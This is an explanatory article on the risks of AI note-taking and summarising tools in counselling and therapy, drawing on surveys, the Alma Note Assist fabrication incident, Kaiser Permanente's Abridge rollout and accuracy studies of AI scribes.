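# Risks of relying on AI summaries and pattern-finding in coaching and counselling

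## What the tools do and why practitioners use them

Coaching and counselling are professional help given mainly through conversation. Counsellors and psychotherapists see people who are grieving, depressed, anxious or living with the effects of abuse, and they often explore a client's past. Coaches mostly see people who are coping well enough and want to change something, such as a manager who now has a larger team or someone considering a new career. The two fields overlap, since some practitioners offer both and a coaching client may turn out to be depressed. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP) treats counselling, psychotherapy and coaching together in its *Artificial Intelligence and technology in therapy member survey report* (2025).

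Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many practitioners have used artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work around a session. An AI note tool, which vendors also call an AI scribe or ambient scribe, turns a recorded, dictated or typed account of a session into a draft note for the practitioner to check and sign. ABC News' *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (2026) describes similar software for office workers, which delivers a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long video call. NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* reports that the versions for therapists generally cost between $19 and $99 a month. Many practitioners use an ordinary chatbot instead.

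### What session notes are for

A session note briefly records what the client brought to the session, what the practitioner noticed and did, whether anyone was at risk, and what the two agreed. Its first purpose is to aid memory. A practitioner with twenty-five clients a week rereads the last note before the next session to continue from where they left off. Notes also let a colleague continue the work if the practitioner changes. McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*, warn that poor documentation threatens patients' safety by obscuring critical information.

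Practitioners use their notes in supervision, the regular review of their work with a more experienced colleague. Where an insurer or a health service pays, the notes support the bill. If a client complains or a case reaches court, the notes may be the only account from the time. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist in New York, told NPR that an error the practitioner misses becomes part of the record, and part of someone's history if a court subpoenas the notes. Coaches usually keep lighter notes and don't answer to an insurer, though an employer who pays for the coaching may expect a report.

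Most of the people who later read the note, such as a supervisor, the client's next practitioner or a judge, did not attend the session. They cannot compare the note with what was said, so any errors the practitioner misses usually stay in it.

### Summaries, patterns and suggestions

AI tools do three jobs for practitioners. They summarise a session as a draft note. They find patterns by extracting themes, trends, risks or scores from one or more sessions, for example a list of the subjects a client has returned to since January. They also suggest next steps, such as a treatment plan, an exercise for the client to do at home or a question for the following week. One product may do all three. Mentalyc's press release *New Survey* describes a tool that drafts progress notes, treatment plans and progress tracking from the same sessions.

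Summaries, patterns and suggestions differ in how easily a practitioner can check them. She can compare a summary with her memory of the past hour. A pattern covers perhaps twelve hours of sessions, which nobody remembers in detail, so checking it properly means rereading the notes or transcripts. A suggestion can't be checked against a record in the same way, so she has to judge whether it suits this client.

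Practitioners use AI for advice at least as much as for clerical help. For *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 people in 30 countries who provide psychotherapy. Among the 418 who had used generative AI (software that produces text or other content on request), 41.9% had used it to help plan treatment, 32.5% for reflective practice or supervision, 30.6% to write session notes, and 17.2% to review or summarise earlier notes. In BACP's survey, 47.5% of the roughly one hundred members who had used a chatbot in their practice wanted suggestions for supporting clients, and 27.3% wanted help with case notes. Neither survey shows how much the advice influenced sessions, and Blease and colleagues did not ask whether practitioners verified it.

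### From the session to the signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the chain of processing behind a draft note. Each stage after the microphone works only from the previous stage's output and has no direct access to the session. The review covers health care in general. It is one author's reading of the literature, without a formal grading of the studies, so it is a better guide to how errors arise than to how often they occur.

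A phone, tablet or laptop picks up the voices and noise in the room and converts the sound into numbers by measuring it thousands of times a second. Anything that made no sound is already lost at this stage, such as a gesture, tears, a glance at the door, or the practitioner's unspoken reasoning about what she was hearing. Much of the material in counselling is of this kind. A long silence leaves a gap in the audio, but the gap doesn't show what kind of silence it was.

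Speech-recognition software then converts the numbers into words. Several wordings may fit the same sounds, so the software selects a likely one using the signal and patterns in earlier data. Fast, overlapping or accented speech and background noise make mistakes more likely. Missing the "t" in "can't" would turn "I can't see him again" into "I can see him again". Errors also affect some clients more than others. Kuhn cites a study of home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients, although the researchers tested only the transcription, not a complete note tool.

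The software also has to identify who is speaking. It separates speech from silence, groups speech that seems to come from the same voice, and gives each voice a role such as therapist or client. A mistake here can change the meaning even when every word is transcribed correctly, for example by attributing the practitioner's question to the client. Identifying speakers is presumably harder in sessions with couples or families, where more people talk and interrupt.

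The result is a transcript, which every later step uses in place of the session itself. Some vendors keep the transcript and delete the audio. The co-chief executive of Berries, an American vendor, told NPR that the company deletes audio immediately and stores the transcripts. Deleting the audio limits what a thief could steal, but it leaves a practitioner who doubts a line of the transcript with only her memory to check it against.

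A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, turns the transcript into a note. It breaks the transcript into small units of text, represents them as numbers, and writes the note by repeatedly predicting a likely next unit. Its predictions depend on the transcript, on statistical patterns learned from a large body of training text, and on the developer's instructions, which usually include a template with headings such as presenting problem, risk, goals and plan.

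A summary reduces an hour of talk to a page, so it leaves most of the talk out. It can also add material. Kuhn lists denied symptoms recorded as present, overstated certainty, details added without support to complete a familiar clinical picture, and secondary concerns given too much space. A template may make this worse, because the model is most likely to fill a heading for risk with a stock phrase about risk, whether or not anyone raised the subject.

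Then the draft goes to the practitioner for review and signature. McCrudden and colleagues, who work at the American online therapy company Talkspace, describe how its Smart Notes tool removes identifying details from the session text, sends the text to the model with the client's treatment plan, and returns a draft. Part of a draft may therefore come from the plan rather than the session. The practitioner must make at least one edit, and the app prompts her to do so if she submits the draft unchanged. The company introduced this rule to prevent passive acceptance, but as described, it would accept a change as small as a comma. Submitted notes were on average 93% similar to the drafts, which McCrudden and colleagues read as a sign that practitioners did not need to make many edits, although hurried checking would produce the same figure.

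Signing the note makes it the practitioner's own statement, and Kuhn stresses that clinicians remain responsible for what they sign. Pattern-finding can then start from these signed notes. If a tool looks for themes in the saved notes of ten sessions, it cannot pick up a remark that was left out of the third note, and it may report a wrong diagnosis from the first as a trend.

### Four kinds of error

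The examples in the table are invented, but each follows from a weakness in the chain.

| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication (often called hallucination) | Content with no basis in the session | The draft mentions a breathing exercise that nobody did. |
| Omission | Something important that is missing from the output | The client remarks on her way out that she has stopped her medication, and the draft has nothing about it. |
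| Misattribution | A statement assigned to the wrong speaker or person | The client describes his brother's drinking, and the draft gives the drinking to the client. |
| Unsupported inference | A guess written as if someone had said or assessed it | The client seems cheerful, nobody asks about suicide, and the draft records no current risk. |

Even satisfied users run into these errors. Kym Tolson, a therapist with thirty years' experience who warmly recommends her tool, told NPR that it sometimes hallucinates and that practitioners have to "double- and triple-check". Omissions are harder to catch than fabricated exercises, which a careful reader may notice on the page. In one simulated test of five tools that Kuhn cites, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. Misattributions and unsupported inferences are also hard to spot because the sentences containing them usually read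 well.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. Suppose a counsellor reads a fluent draft note, finds nothing wrong in it and signs. The draft omits a remark about medication, and nothing in it reminds her of the remark. She might have remembered it if she had started from a blank page. Kuhn observes that when a note reads as if a clinician wrote it, readers may not give it the scrutiny it needs.

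Anchoring is the influence of the first account a person reads on the judgement they then form. It can happen even when every sentence in a draft summary is accurate. In one session, a client might speak for half an hour about his workload and for ten minutes, with difficulty, about his mother's death. A draft could open with stress at work and close with a line on bereavement without containing a false statement. But a counsellor who reads it before collecting her own thoughts may build her formulation (the working explanation of the client's difficulties and what keeps them going) around the job. Careful proofreading will not help her much, because there is no error to find. Settling her own view before opening the draft would help.

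### Why practitioners use the tools

The most obvious benefit is saved time. Tolson told NPR that a note that used to take her 15 to 20 minutes now takes about two. For a practitioner with twenty to thirty sessions a week, that would free between four and nine hours. In the National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025), a survey of 528 people, those who used AI to save administrative time reported a smaller saving, averaging 3.89 hours a week. Blease and colleagues found that 82.8% of the users they surveyed felt the tools had lightened their workload.

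These are all impressions from people who chose to use the tools. Measurements in general health care are less encouraging. The largest multisite study that Kuhn reviewed found modest average time savings, larger for primary care clinicians than for specialists, and no reduction in after-hours work on records. Talkspace could not measure the time its practitioners spent on notes. McCrudden and colleagues found that full-time staff went from 15.5 to 16.5 completed sessions a week after the tool was introduced, with no significant change in working hours. They make no causal claim, and their supplementary analysis suggests that caseloads may have grown even without the tool. If the tool did cause the rise, some of the time it saved went into seeing more clients rather than into rest.

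A second reason to use these tools is that a practitioner who does not have to write during the session can pay attention to the client instead. *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, an analysis of professionals' written survey answers, describes the therapeutic alliance (the quality of the working relationship between therapist and client) as the best replicated predictor of how treatment turns out. Blease and colleagues cite interview studies in which therapists who used AI for documentation said they had a lighter mental load and were more present in sessions. But Cohen thinks clients who know that something else is listening may subtly change what they disclose, so even an accurate note might record a more guarded conversation.

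The tools may matter most to practitioners who find paperwork hard. Mentalyc reports that 24% of 802 therapists who use or have tried its product have ADHD, autism or a similar condition, and argues that problems with working memory and with starting tasks make it especially hard to write notes from memory hours later. Mentalyc has a commercial interest in this claim, and its respondents had already chosen to try the product, so the percentage is weak evidence about the profession at large. The argument is still plausible, and it probably also applies to practitioners who have dyslexia or write in a second language. The tools should be compared with what practitioners do without them, and a tired practitioner who writes up sessions days later also leaves things out.

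### How many practitioners use them

In an early survey, BACP sent a questionnaire to 56,166 members on 25 July 2024 and received 4,976 replies by 8 August, a response rate of 8.9%. Of the respondents, 11.6% said they had knowingly used AI in their practice, and 0.5%, about two dozen people, used generative AI for client case notes. Paper was still the most common medium for notes, at 61.1%. Two-thirds (66.4%) worried about the accuracy of AI's recommendations. Some respondents may have been confused about the technology. While 5.8% had used ChatGPT in their counselling practice, only 2% said they had used a large language model, even though the question explained the term as an AI chatbot. The 11.6% was only a rough figure at the time, because few members replied and the question depended on their knowing what counts as AI, and it is certainly out of date now.

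Later surveys give much higher numbers. In the American Psychological Association's 2025 practitioner survey, cited by Blease and colleagues, 56% of psychologists used AI tools in practice. According to the public broadcaster WRVO (2025), the share was 29% a year earlier, and nearly a third of respondents now used the tools monthly. Much of this use is for office work. The association's Vaile Wright mentioned emails, homework assignments and report writing alongside AI scribes. Psychiatrists, who are medical doctors with a separate professional body, answered a narrower question in January 2026. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026), 26% of more than 2,000 respondents used AI for clinical notes.

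Blease and colleagues found in the first quarter of 2026 that 54.6% of their respondents had deliberately used generative AI in psychotherapy, but this includes people who had done so only once. Over half of the respondents worked in Germany, and recruitment through professional networks may have attracted enthusiasts. Use was somewhat higher among rural practitioners than urban ones. Blease and colleagues suggest, cautiously because the rural group was small, that practitioners with few colleagues nearby may turn to software for a second opinion.

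Use can become almost universal when a company builds the tool into its own platform. At Talkspace, where both practitioner and client must consent, an average of 94% of full-time practitioners and 72% of contract practitioners used Smart Notes each week. Elsewhere, the typical user works with a general chatbot. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 84.7% of users had used ChatGPT, while 1.9% had used Heidi, a product made for clinical notes. Only 18.3% of all respondents had any professional training in AI in the previous year.

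## AI notes in use at Alma and Kaiser Permanente

Alma, an American company, also built an AI note tool into its platform. Therapists in private practice join Alma for help with insurers, payments and record-keeping. In the summer of 2024 the company announced Note Assist, which drafts progress notes with technology from Upheal, a Czech start-up. In *Introducing Note Assist*, Alma promised "insurance-compliant notes in just minutes".

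Alma first piloted the tool with a group of early users. They spent 50% less time writing progress notes, according to the technology news site Vator, and 88% said the tool was easy to use. Alma's launch announcement said the pilot notes were twice as long as average, which the company took as a sign of greater completeness and accuracy. Length is poor evidence of accuracy, because invented material also makes a note longer. Alexis Mercado, a family therapist who uses the tool, said in the same announcement that it had relieved the pressure to finish notes within 24 hours, and called its output a useful first draft.

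### False histories at Alma

Some of these drafts contained serious errors in early December 2024. ClearHealthCosts, an American news site, obtained a transcript of therapists' complaints from Alma's internal forum. One therapist wrote that a note recorded past child sexual abuse and a medical condition, neither of which the client had experienced. Another reported a note that described the client as a child abuser. A third wrote that notes listed substance abuse and suicidal issues that the clients did not have, and that some recorded that the therapist had reviewed no interventions.

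A fourth complaint seems milder. The therapist found extra lines below the usual treatment plan notes, saying for each of the client's goals that the session had not addressed it. Those lines may have been true, since few sessions cover every goal. But the therapist had not written them, and an insurer might conclude from them that the therapy was no longer following its plan.

The note about a child abuser could also do a different kind of harm. Therapists in the United States must report suspected child abuse, so a colleague who later took over the case and read the note could reasonably ask why nobody had made a report.

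Alma's staff answered quickly on the forum. After checking with Upheal, one of them explained that the AI had hallucinated. He apologised and added that such issues can occur while the team refines the technology. Alma and Upheal later told ClearHealthCosts in a joint statement that the problem had affected roughly 1% of all the notes Note Assist had generated since its launch, and that the inaccuracies were in one section of each affected note. They said they had resolved the issue in under two business days and that it had not recurred.

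The posts cannot show how many therapists had the problem, because ClearHealthCosts published only a handful, without names, and therapists with accurate notes had no reason to complain. Outsiders also could not compare the notes with the sessions. Still, Alma's staff accepted that the software had produced false content, so only the amount is in dispute.

The companies' figure is hard to interpret. They gave no total number of notes and did not explain how they had identified the faulty ones. If they counted complaints, they missed every note that a therapist signed without noticing the error. The figure is also a percentage of all notes from months of use, although the fault was brief. If therapists had written notes at a steady rate since the summer, two working days would account for about 2% of the total, so 1% of the total would be about half of the notes from those days. The real share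 was probably lower, because use of the tool was presumably growing and the fault may have begun before anyone reported it. Even so, therapists who used Note Assist during those days faced a risk of faulty notes well above 1%.

A cluster of errors within a few days suggests a specific fault, perhaps a software change that engineers could reverse. Even if they reversed it, language models would still tend to add unsupported material. Maelisa McCaffrey, a psychologist who trains therapists in documentation, tested Upheal's own product by creating a note and reading it critically. She found a pregnancy that nobody had mentioned, mistakes in names and some major omissions. A trial this small cannot show how often such errors occur, but it suggests that the December fault was not their only cause.

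### The path of a false line

The therapists who complained had caught the errors in their AI notes. If one of them had missed an error, the words "history of childhood sexual abuse" could have stayed in the draft.

The best time to remove a false line from an AI-generated note is before the therapist signs it, ideally on the day of the session, while the therapist still remembers what was said and the material behind the note still exists. That material is the best evidence that the line is false, but it doesn't last long. Alma and Upheal told ClearHealthCosts that their platform automatically deletes the data behind a note once the therapist finalises it. Ensora Health, which sells record systems to therapists, deletes recordings within 24 hours of generating the note.

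Frederic Reamer, a retired professor of social work who often testifies as an expert witness in cases against practitioners, worries most about practitioners signing AI notes that they haven't checked properly. He told ClearHealthCosts that those most attracted to the notes may be so eager to save time that they are less likely to proofread carefully. If he is right, a low error rate is less reassuring, because the errors would fall disproportionately on people who don't look for them. Reamer called his evidence anecdotal. Practitioners had admitted to him that they had missed errors, but he had found no reputable studies of accuracy at the time. He advises reading every word before locking the note, because "you can't unring that bell", though he considers the software "really quite good" at capturing a session.

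Once the therapist signs, the line can enter the treatment plan, which sets out the goals of therapy. Upheal's *AI therapy notes* recommends platforms that connect each note to the plan and flag goals that have not progressed. A therapist who accepts the false history might add a goal about trauma. The software could then flag a lack of progress on it every week, which would make the abuse look like a neglected problem. She could still stop the error by asking what the client had said to justify the goal. A therapist who had known the client for a year would probably notice that something was wrong, but a colleague who had taken over the case last week would not.

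Insurers may audit the notes and the plan. Practice of the Practice, a podcast for therapists, cited research by Alma in an episode promoting Upheal, reporting that 93% of therapists worry about whether their notes would pass an audit. An auditor has no recording of the session and can check only whether the documents are complete and consistent. The invented abuse would pass because it matches the plan. An auditor is more likely to notice a false statement that the therapist had used no interventions, because it suggests that the insurer paid for an hour without treatment. By this stage, a correction in the therapist's own system may not reach the insurer's copy.

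The therapist also sees the line again before the next session. The assistant in Upheal's *Notes & documentation* draws on earlier session notes and treatment plans to help her prepare. Ensora Health offers summaries that compile a client's signed notes, so that clinicians don't have to search the chart. A clinician who did search it might notice that only one note mentions the abuse, but a compiled summary could list the abuse alongside facts the client has confirmed many times. Anchoring then adds to the damage, because the therapist may take the client's ordinary reluctance to talk about his parents as a sign of abuse.

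The therapist can still ask the client, who is the only other person who knows what was said and whose memory of his own life does not depend on the transcript. Reamer described a practitioner who read the AI note of her own therapy session. She and her therapist found errors in it and put its accuracy at about 95 to 97%, which would leave one or two wrong statements in a note of thirty. Showing clients their notes would catch many fabrications of this kind, but a client who reads, falsely, that he was abused as a child may be badly shaken and may trust the therapist less.

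If the line isn't corrected, it may eventually reach a court. Reamer expects opposing lawyers to subpoena AI-generated notes (demand them by legal order), find errors and use them against the practitioner, though he doubts this will be common. The closest case that reporters have described involved typed therapy messages, not AI notes. Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court* describes Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner who brought a pregnancy discrimination claim against her former employer. The employer's lawyers subpoenaed her messages to her therapist and used them in its defence. Talkspace said it had not produced the transcripts and that only Kamrass could have disclosed them. The judge ruled for the employer.

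Kamrass could at least see her own words. A client whose AI notes included an invented history would have to show that she had never said it, perhaps years after the company deleted the transcript, and her therapist's signature on the notes would be evidence against her.

### Kaiser Permanente and Abridge

Reamer was thinking of practitioners who choose a tool to save time, but some therapists at Kaiser Permanente say their employer is pushing them to use one. Kaiser is a non-profit organisation that insures and treats people. It had 12.5 million members when it announced the rollout of Abridge, a tool that records a visit and drafts the note (Kaiser Permanente, 2024). Kaiser made Abridge available at 40 hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. It said that patients must consent and that clinicians would review each note before entering it in the record.

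The Kaiser Permanente Division of Research counted 7,260 physicians who used the AI notes tool in 2,576,627 patient encounters between October 2023 and December 2024. It found that users were more likely to work in mental health and a few other fields. The figures include psychiatrists, who are physicians, but not the social workers and psychologists who provide therapy at Kaiser.

Some of those social workers spoke to the reporter Roxsy Lin, whose article appeared in June 2026 in The Markup as *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* and in the Los Angeles Times as *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI*. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a clinical social worker in Oakland, told Lin that Kaiser had required staff to see more patients in recent years, with "barely enough time to go to the bathroom" between them. She said staff who refuse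 the extra patients may face discipline.

Marcucci-Morris is also a union steward and represents colleagues in meetings when Kaiser investigates them over late notes or heavy caseloads. She said managers in those meetings frequently recommend Abridge as a way to save time and avoid further discipline, which she considers coercive. In her view, the colleagues she knows who use Abridge do so to protect their jobs, not because they trust it. Ligia Pacheco, who provides remote therapy for Kaiser in Southern California, said a supervisor told a co-worker who had raised concerns about AI that it was unprofessional to share personal beliefs on the subject at work.

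Kaiser told Lin in reply that it records no one without their knowledge and consent, that it stores recordings for no longer than 14 days, and that its data processing complies with HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health information. It added that Abridge lets clinicians spend more time on patients and less on administration. Kaiser did not address the account of the disciplinary meetings. In Proof News' *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe said that the tool is optional for providers and patients, but he did not respond to questions about labour concerns.

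Both accounts could be true, because a tool can be optional under the rules and still be hard to refuse when a manager suggests it during an investigation. But as a steward, Marcucci-Morris mostly meets colleagues who are already in trouble, so her cases can't show how common the pressure is. She also sits on the union's bargaining committee in a dispute where AI is a central issue. Kaiser's mental health staff in Northern California held a one-day strike over it in March 2026, and KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI* (2026) reported in September that the two sides still had no contract after more than a year of negotiations. Kaiser also has an interest in how the public sees the tool.

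Colleagues who have tried Abridge disagree about its notes. Lisa Whelan, a clinical social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, told Proof News that the drafts are "pretty darn good", and she likes having the transcript to consult when she finishes her notes after a busy day. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist in Oakland, said in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) that he and his colleagues end up correcting the drafts, and that the software is poor at picking up emotional tone. He said that with a manic patient, the way something is said matters more than the words. Missing tone is a weakness of any note that software writes from a transcript, and Whelan's experience may differ partly because she works in a pain clinic.

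### Time to check

Boyer fears that managers will plan his schedule around the time they expect Abridge to save. He would then have more patients and more drafts to correct in the same working week. The average saving may be too small to plan around. Proof News cites a study by Kaiser's own researchers, who put the time saved across Northern California at over 15,700 hours in a year. Kaiser counted 2.6 million encounters over fifteen months, so the saving was roughly half a minute per encounter. Therapists write longer notes than many doctors and might save more. HealthDay cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users saved more than half an hour a day. But if an employer books one more client because of such a saving, that session would use up the time, and the therapist needs some of it to check the notes.

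A thorough check also takes longer than vendors' estimates of time saved suggest. An hour of conversation runs to perhaps 7,000 words, which takes nearly half an hour to read. Upheal estimates that writing a note from scratch takes 10 to 20 minutes. Checking a draft line by line against the full transcript could therefore take longer than writing the note unaided, and few therapists will do it routinely. Most will compare the draft with their memory and perhaps look up a doubtful passage, as Whelan can. Memory works best straight after the session, but a therapist with no gap between clients may not open the draft until evening, when six or seven conversations have become harder to tell apart.

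Discipline over late notes makes this worse. A manager can easily see that a note is late, but can't see that it is wrong without knowing what happened in the session. A therapist under investigation therefore has a much stronger reason to sign quickly than to read carefully. This pressure could turn even a sceptic into the hurried proofreader Reamer describes. Marcucci-Morris told Proof News she fears that mandatory use would leave less time for documentation, even though notes would need to be checked for errors.

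Kaiser relies on physicians to review the AI notes because the technology is not perfect, its vice president for AI, Daniel Yang, said in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*. He called hallucinations "quite rare". Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the same outlet that humans are bad at staying vigilant over time. Staying vigilant gets harder as errors become rarer, because reviewers more often find nothing.

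Abridge told KFF Health News, in a statement HealthDay published, that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after it deploys a model. This feedback can reveal errors that clinicians notice and correct. As at Talkspace, though, fewer edits could mean that the drafts have improved or that clinicians are reading them less carefully.

None of the reporting on Kaiser measures how many errors the mental health notes contain. Yang gave no error rate, and the therapists described their own experience. Counting errors would take a study that compares notes with recordings. The staff accounts do give a plausible reason why errors might get through.

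### What clients leave out

Therapists can only check a note against what the client said, however much time they have, and several believe that clients say less when a device is recording. Marcucci-Morris told Lin that recording a therapy session changes human behaviour and the patient's demeanour. The New York therapist Marisa Cohen made a similar point to NPR. Adriana Webb, a Kaiser social worker in Los Angeles, sees patients with diagnoses such as HIV who often don't want the diagnosis even in their chart. Such patients might well avoid mentioning it in a recorded session.

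These are impressions, and none of the three compared recorded sessions with unrecorded ones. Marcucci-Morris has chosen not to use Abridge with her patients, so she is not describing a change she saw in her own sessions. Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, gave NPR a more concrete but slightly different account. She had asked for time to research her therapist's AI tool before agreeing to it. Halfway through the session, she noticed that the therapist had stopped taking notes and that an iPad was recording. Quinn froze briefly, then went on talking. She felt violated only afterwards, and she cancelled her next appointment and found another therapist. Because she had not consented, her case is a poor guide to how clients who have consented would react.

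Clients may consent and still feel uneasy. Marcucci-Morris said that Kaiser staff often tell patients the tool will reduce their doctor's burnout and give the doctor more time with family, so patients may feel guilty about refusing. When Pacheco's own doctor told her the app would be on, she declined, and the doctor's evident discomfort later led her to change doctors. A less confident patient might have agreed and then chosen her words carefully. Other clients may open up more because the therapist is looking at them instead of writing. Kaiser said in its 2024 announcement that patients had received the tool well.

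If a client does hold back, proofreading the note will not reveal what is missing. Suppose a man has started drinking again and decides not to mention it while a phone on the table is recording. The transcript would be accurate and the draft note would match it, so the therapist would find nothing to change. A researcher who compared the note with the recording would also find no errors. After ten such sessions, a pattern-finding tool would report that he had not mentioned alcohol since the spring, and the therapist might take this as a sign of progress.

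Clients have always kept things from their therapists, and handwritten notes miss those things too. But a therapist who writes her own note may add that the client seemed guarded or changed the subject when she asked about his weekends. An AI draft based on the session audio is unlikely to include that impression unless she voiced it during the session.

Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, told KFF Health News that she now has to say her examination findings out loud so that the AI scribe can document them. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a surgeon in Minnesota, keeps some findings to herself when a patient is frightened and records them after the visit. Therapists have even more reason to hold back. Telling a client "you look close to tears" may stop the tears or bring them on, so a therapist who says it only to get it into the notes has altered the session. If she stays silent,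 she has to remember the moment and add it to the draft herself.

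## How accurate AI notes are in mental health consultations

*Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a psychiatrist in Dubai tried an AI note tool for the first time, with a role-player as the patient. When the patient was restless, the psychiatrist said, "I can see that you're fidgeting while you're sitting right now", so that the software would pick it up.

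In March 2025, eight psychiatrists from a psychiatric hospital held consultations at a university simulation centre with four people trained to play patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, schizophrenia, mania and depression. Three of the psychiatrists were consultants, two were specialists and three were in training. In some consultations they typed their own notes. In others, a tool recorded the conversation and used a psychiatric template to draft a note, which the psychiatrists could edit but not rewrite. The researchers then led one group discussion with the psychiatrists and another with the role-players, and sorted the comments into six themes: attention to the patient, relief from paperwork, support for clinical skill, trust in the software, privacy and stigma, and a general preference for consultations with the tool.

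Attention to the patient was the most prominent theme. The role-player with obsessive-compulsive disorder picked at her dress as a symptom. She said psychiatrists noticed as soon as she started when they used the tool, but only after a lot more picking when they were typing. But the consultations with the tool always came second, so the psychiatrists may have noticed sooner because they already knew the scenario. They were also new to the software, and their enthusiasm might fade with use.

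The discussions produced examples of errors but no error rate. One psychiatrist had seen a draft that described a patient's affect (outward emotional expression) as "euphoric" when it was not. Psychiatrists judge affect largely from a patient's face, voice and movement, which transcripts mostly leave out.

### How a question about voices became a finding

Another psychiatrist asked a patient, "could you hear any voices", and the draft note read "denied auditory hallucinations". In medical notes, "denied" means only that the patient answered no. The psychiatrist called it a very good interpretation. With notes like this, a psychiatrist can question a frightened patient in ordinary language and still give the next doctor the standard term, without having to translate it.

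The translation also makes the patient's answer broader. An auditory hallucination can be any sound without an outside source, including music, footsteps or knocking. A patient who hears knocking at night could truthfully say no to a question about voices, and the note would imply that she had denied hearing knocking too.

The word "denied" also implies that somebody asked. Bokhari and colleagues warn that such a line may suggest an assessment that the psychiatrist made in a different form or did not make at all. Suppose a patient talks coherently for forty minutes and nobody mentions voices. The template has a heading for unusual perceptions, and the model may fill it with the stock phrase "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist might remember that she never asked, but a colleague who reads the note next year could not tell.

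This is an unsupported inference, and it can do more harm than a blank. A blank may prompt the next practitioner to ask, whereas "denied" implies that someone already has. The same could happen with suicide risk in counselling. A counsellor might ask a distressed client only whether he feels safe to go home tonight. If he says yes and the draft reads "denied suicidal ideation", the note records an answer to a question about suicidal thoughts that the counsellor never asked. Most notes contain that line, so it would not startle a therapist as the false histories in Alma's notes did.

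The inference may be true. If the patient in the forty-minute conversation has never heard a voice, checking the note against her condition would reveal no mistake. Only the recording would show that the line has no basis. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) applied this stricter standard when they tested seven tools for *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, counting "no chest pain" as a fabrication if nobody had discussed chest pain.

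A template can also make gaps visible. In Dubai, one draft stated that the psychiatrist had not assessed forensic history (the patient's past contact with the criminal law), and another marked missed points as "not done". The psychiatrists found these prompts useful. Bokhari and colleagues did not test how reliably the tool marked gaps instead of filling them. They warn about the hallucinations example in their results, but say in their discussion that the translation lost no meaning.

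### Psychologists' ratings in Norway

*AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (Engan, Landstad and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool called Noteless in real consultations at nine Norwegian rehabilitation centres. Eighteen physicians and 13 psychologists used it for about four weeks in early 2025. In the last week, they each rated one draft admission note on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.3, and the two professions gave almost the same overall score. They differed clearly only on succinctness, which the psychologists rated 3.7 and the physicians 4.7.

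This comparison includes only one note from each of 12 psychologists and 18 physicians. If the professions did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred comparisons (P = .01). But the researchers compared eight qualities and did not adjust for the number of tests. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about a third. A standard correction would lower the P value threshold to about .006, which this result probably does not meet. The psychologists were also about 17 years younger on average, so the gap might have more to do with age than with profession. The result justifies repeating the comparison with more psychologists.

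The psychologists may have given the AI notes a low mark for succinctness simply because they found them wordy. A low mark normally means that a note is too long, and the psychologists rated the notes slightly higher than the physicians did for thoroughness. Engan and colleagues suggest instead that psychologists may want to keep the psychosocial detail that a concise summary drops, but that explanation doesn't fit the score well.

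A wordy draft can still leave out important information. One participant in a study by Engan and colleagues wrote that the tool filtered out parts of the conversation about upbringing and conflicts. Another found that the note listed medications nobody had mentioned, and said that editing the draft took longer than writing a better note from scratch. Others were glad that the tool had recorded things they had not managed to write down. Engan and colleagues do not give the commenters' professions and did not check any notes against recordings.

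Counselling sessions have received even less study. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Large Language Models in Summarizing Mental Health Counseling Sessions* (2024), five psychologists and doctors rated summaries by several language models. They graded fabrication only as extensive, minimal or absent, which is too coarse to give an error rate. Newer models have since replaced the ones they rated. PubMed, the main index of medical research, appears to list no test from 2025 or 2026 that checks AI notes against real or role-played counselling sessions, so practitioners have to look to general medicine for error rates.

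### Three error rates and what they count

Published error rates for AI notes vary widely. The tools differed in quality, but much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Bokhari and colleagues quote an overall error rate of 1–3%. Kuhn quotes figures showing that 70% of draft notes contained at least one error and that 26.3% of key clinical elements were missing or wrong.

The 1–3% figure comes from *Beyond human ears*, a commentary by Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025) with no new data. They call it an overall error rate in one place and a fabrication rate in another. A main source for it is *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, in which Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested language models that write clinical notes. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences, and the reported per-sentence rates were 1.47% for fabrication and 3.45%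 for omission. Omissions alone exceed 3%, so an overall rate of 1–3% understates the errors in that study. Asgari and colleagues worked at Tortus AI, a London company that makes an AI note tool and has an interest in low figures.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. A researcher and a doctor in training read each script aloud with one of two commercial tools running, and repeated readings produced 44 draft notes. Doctors reviewed the notes and found 127 errors, with at least one in 31 of the 44 notes (70%). A note that lacks one detail counts towards that 70% the same as a note with ten mistakes.

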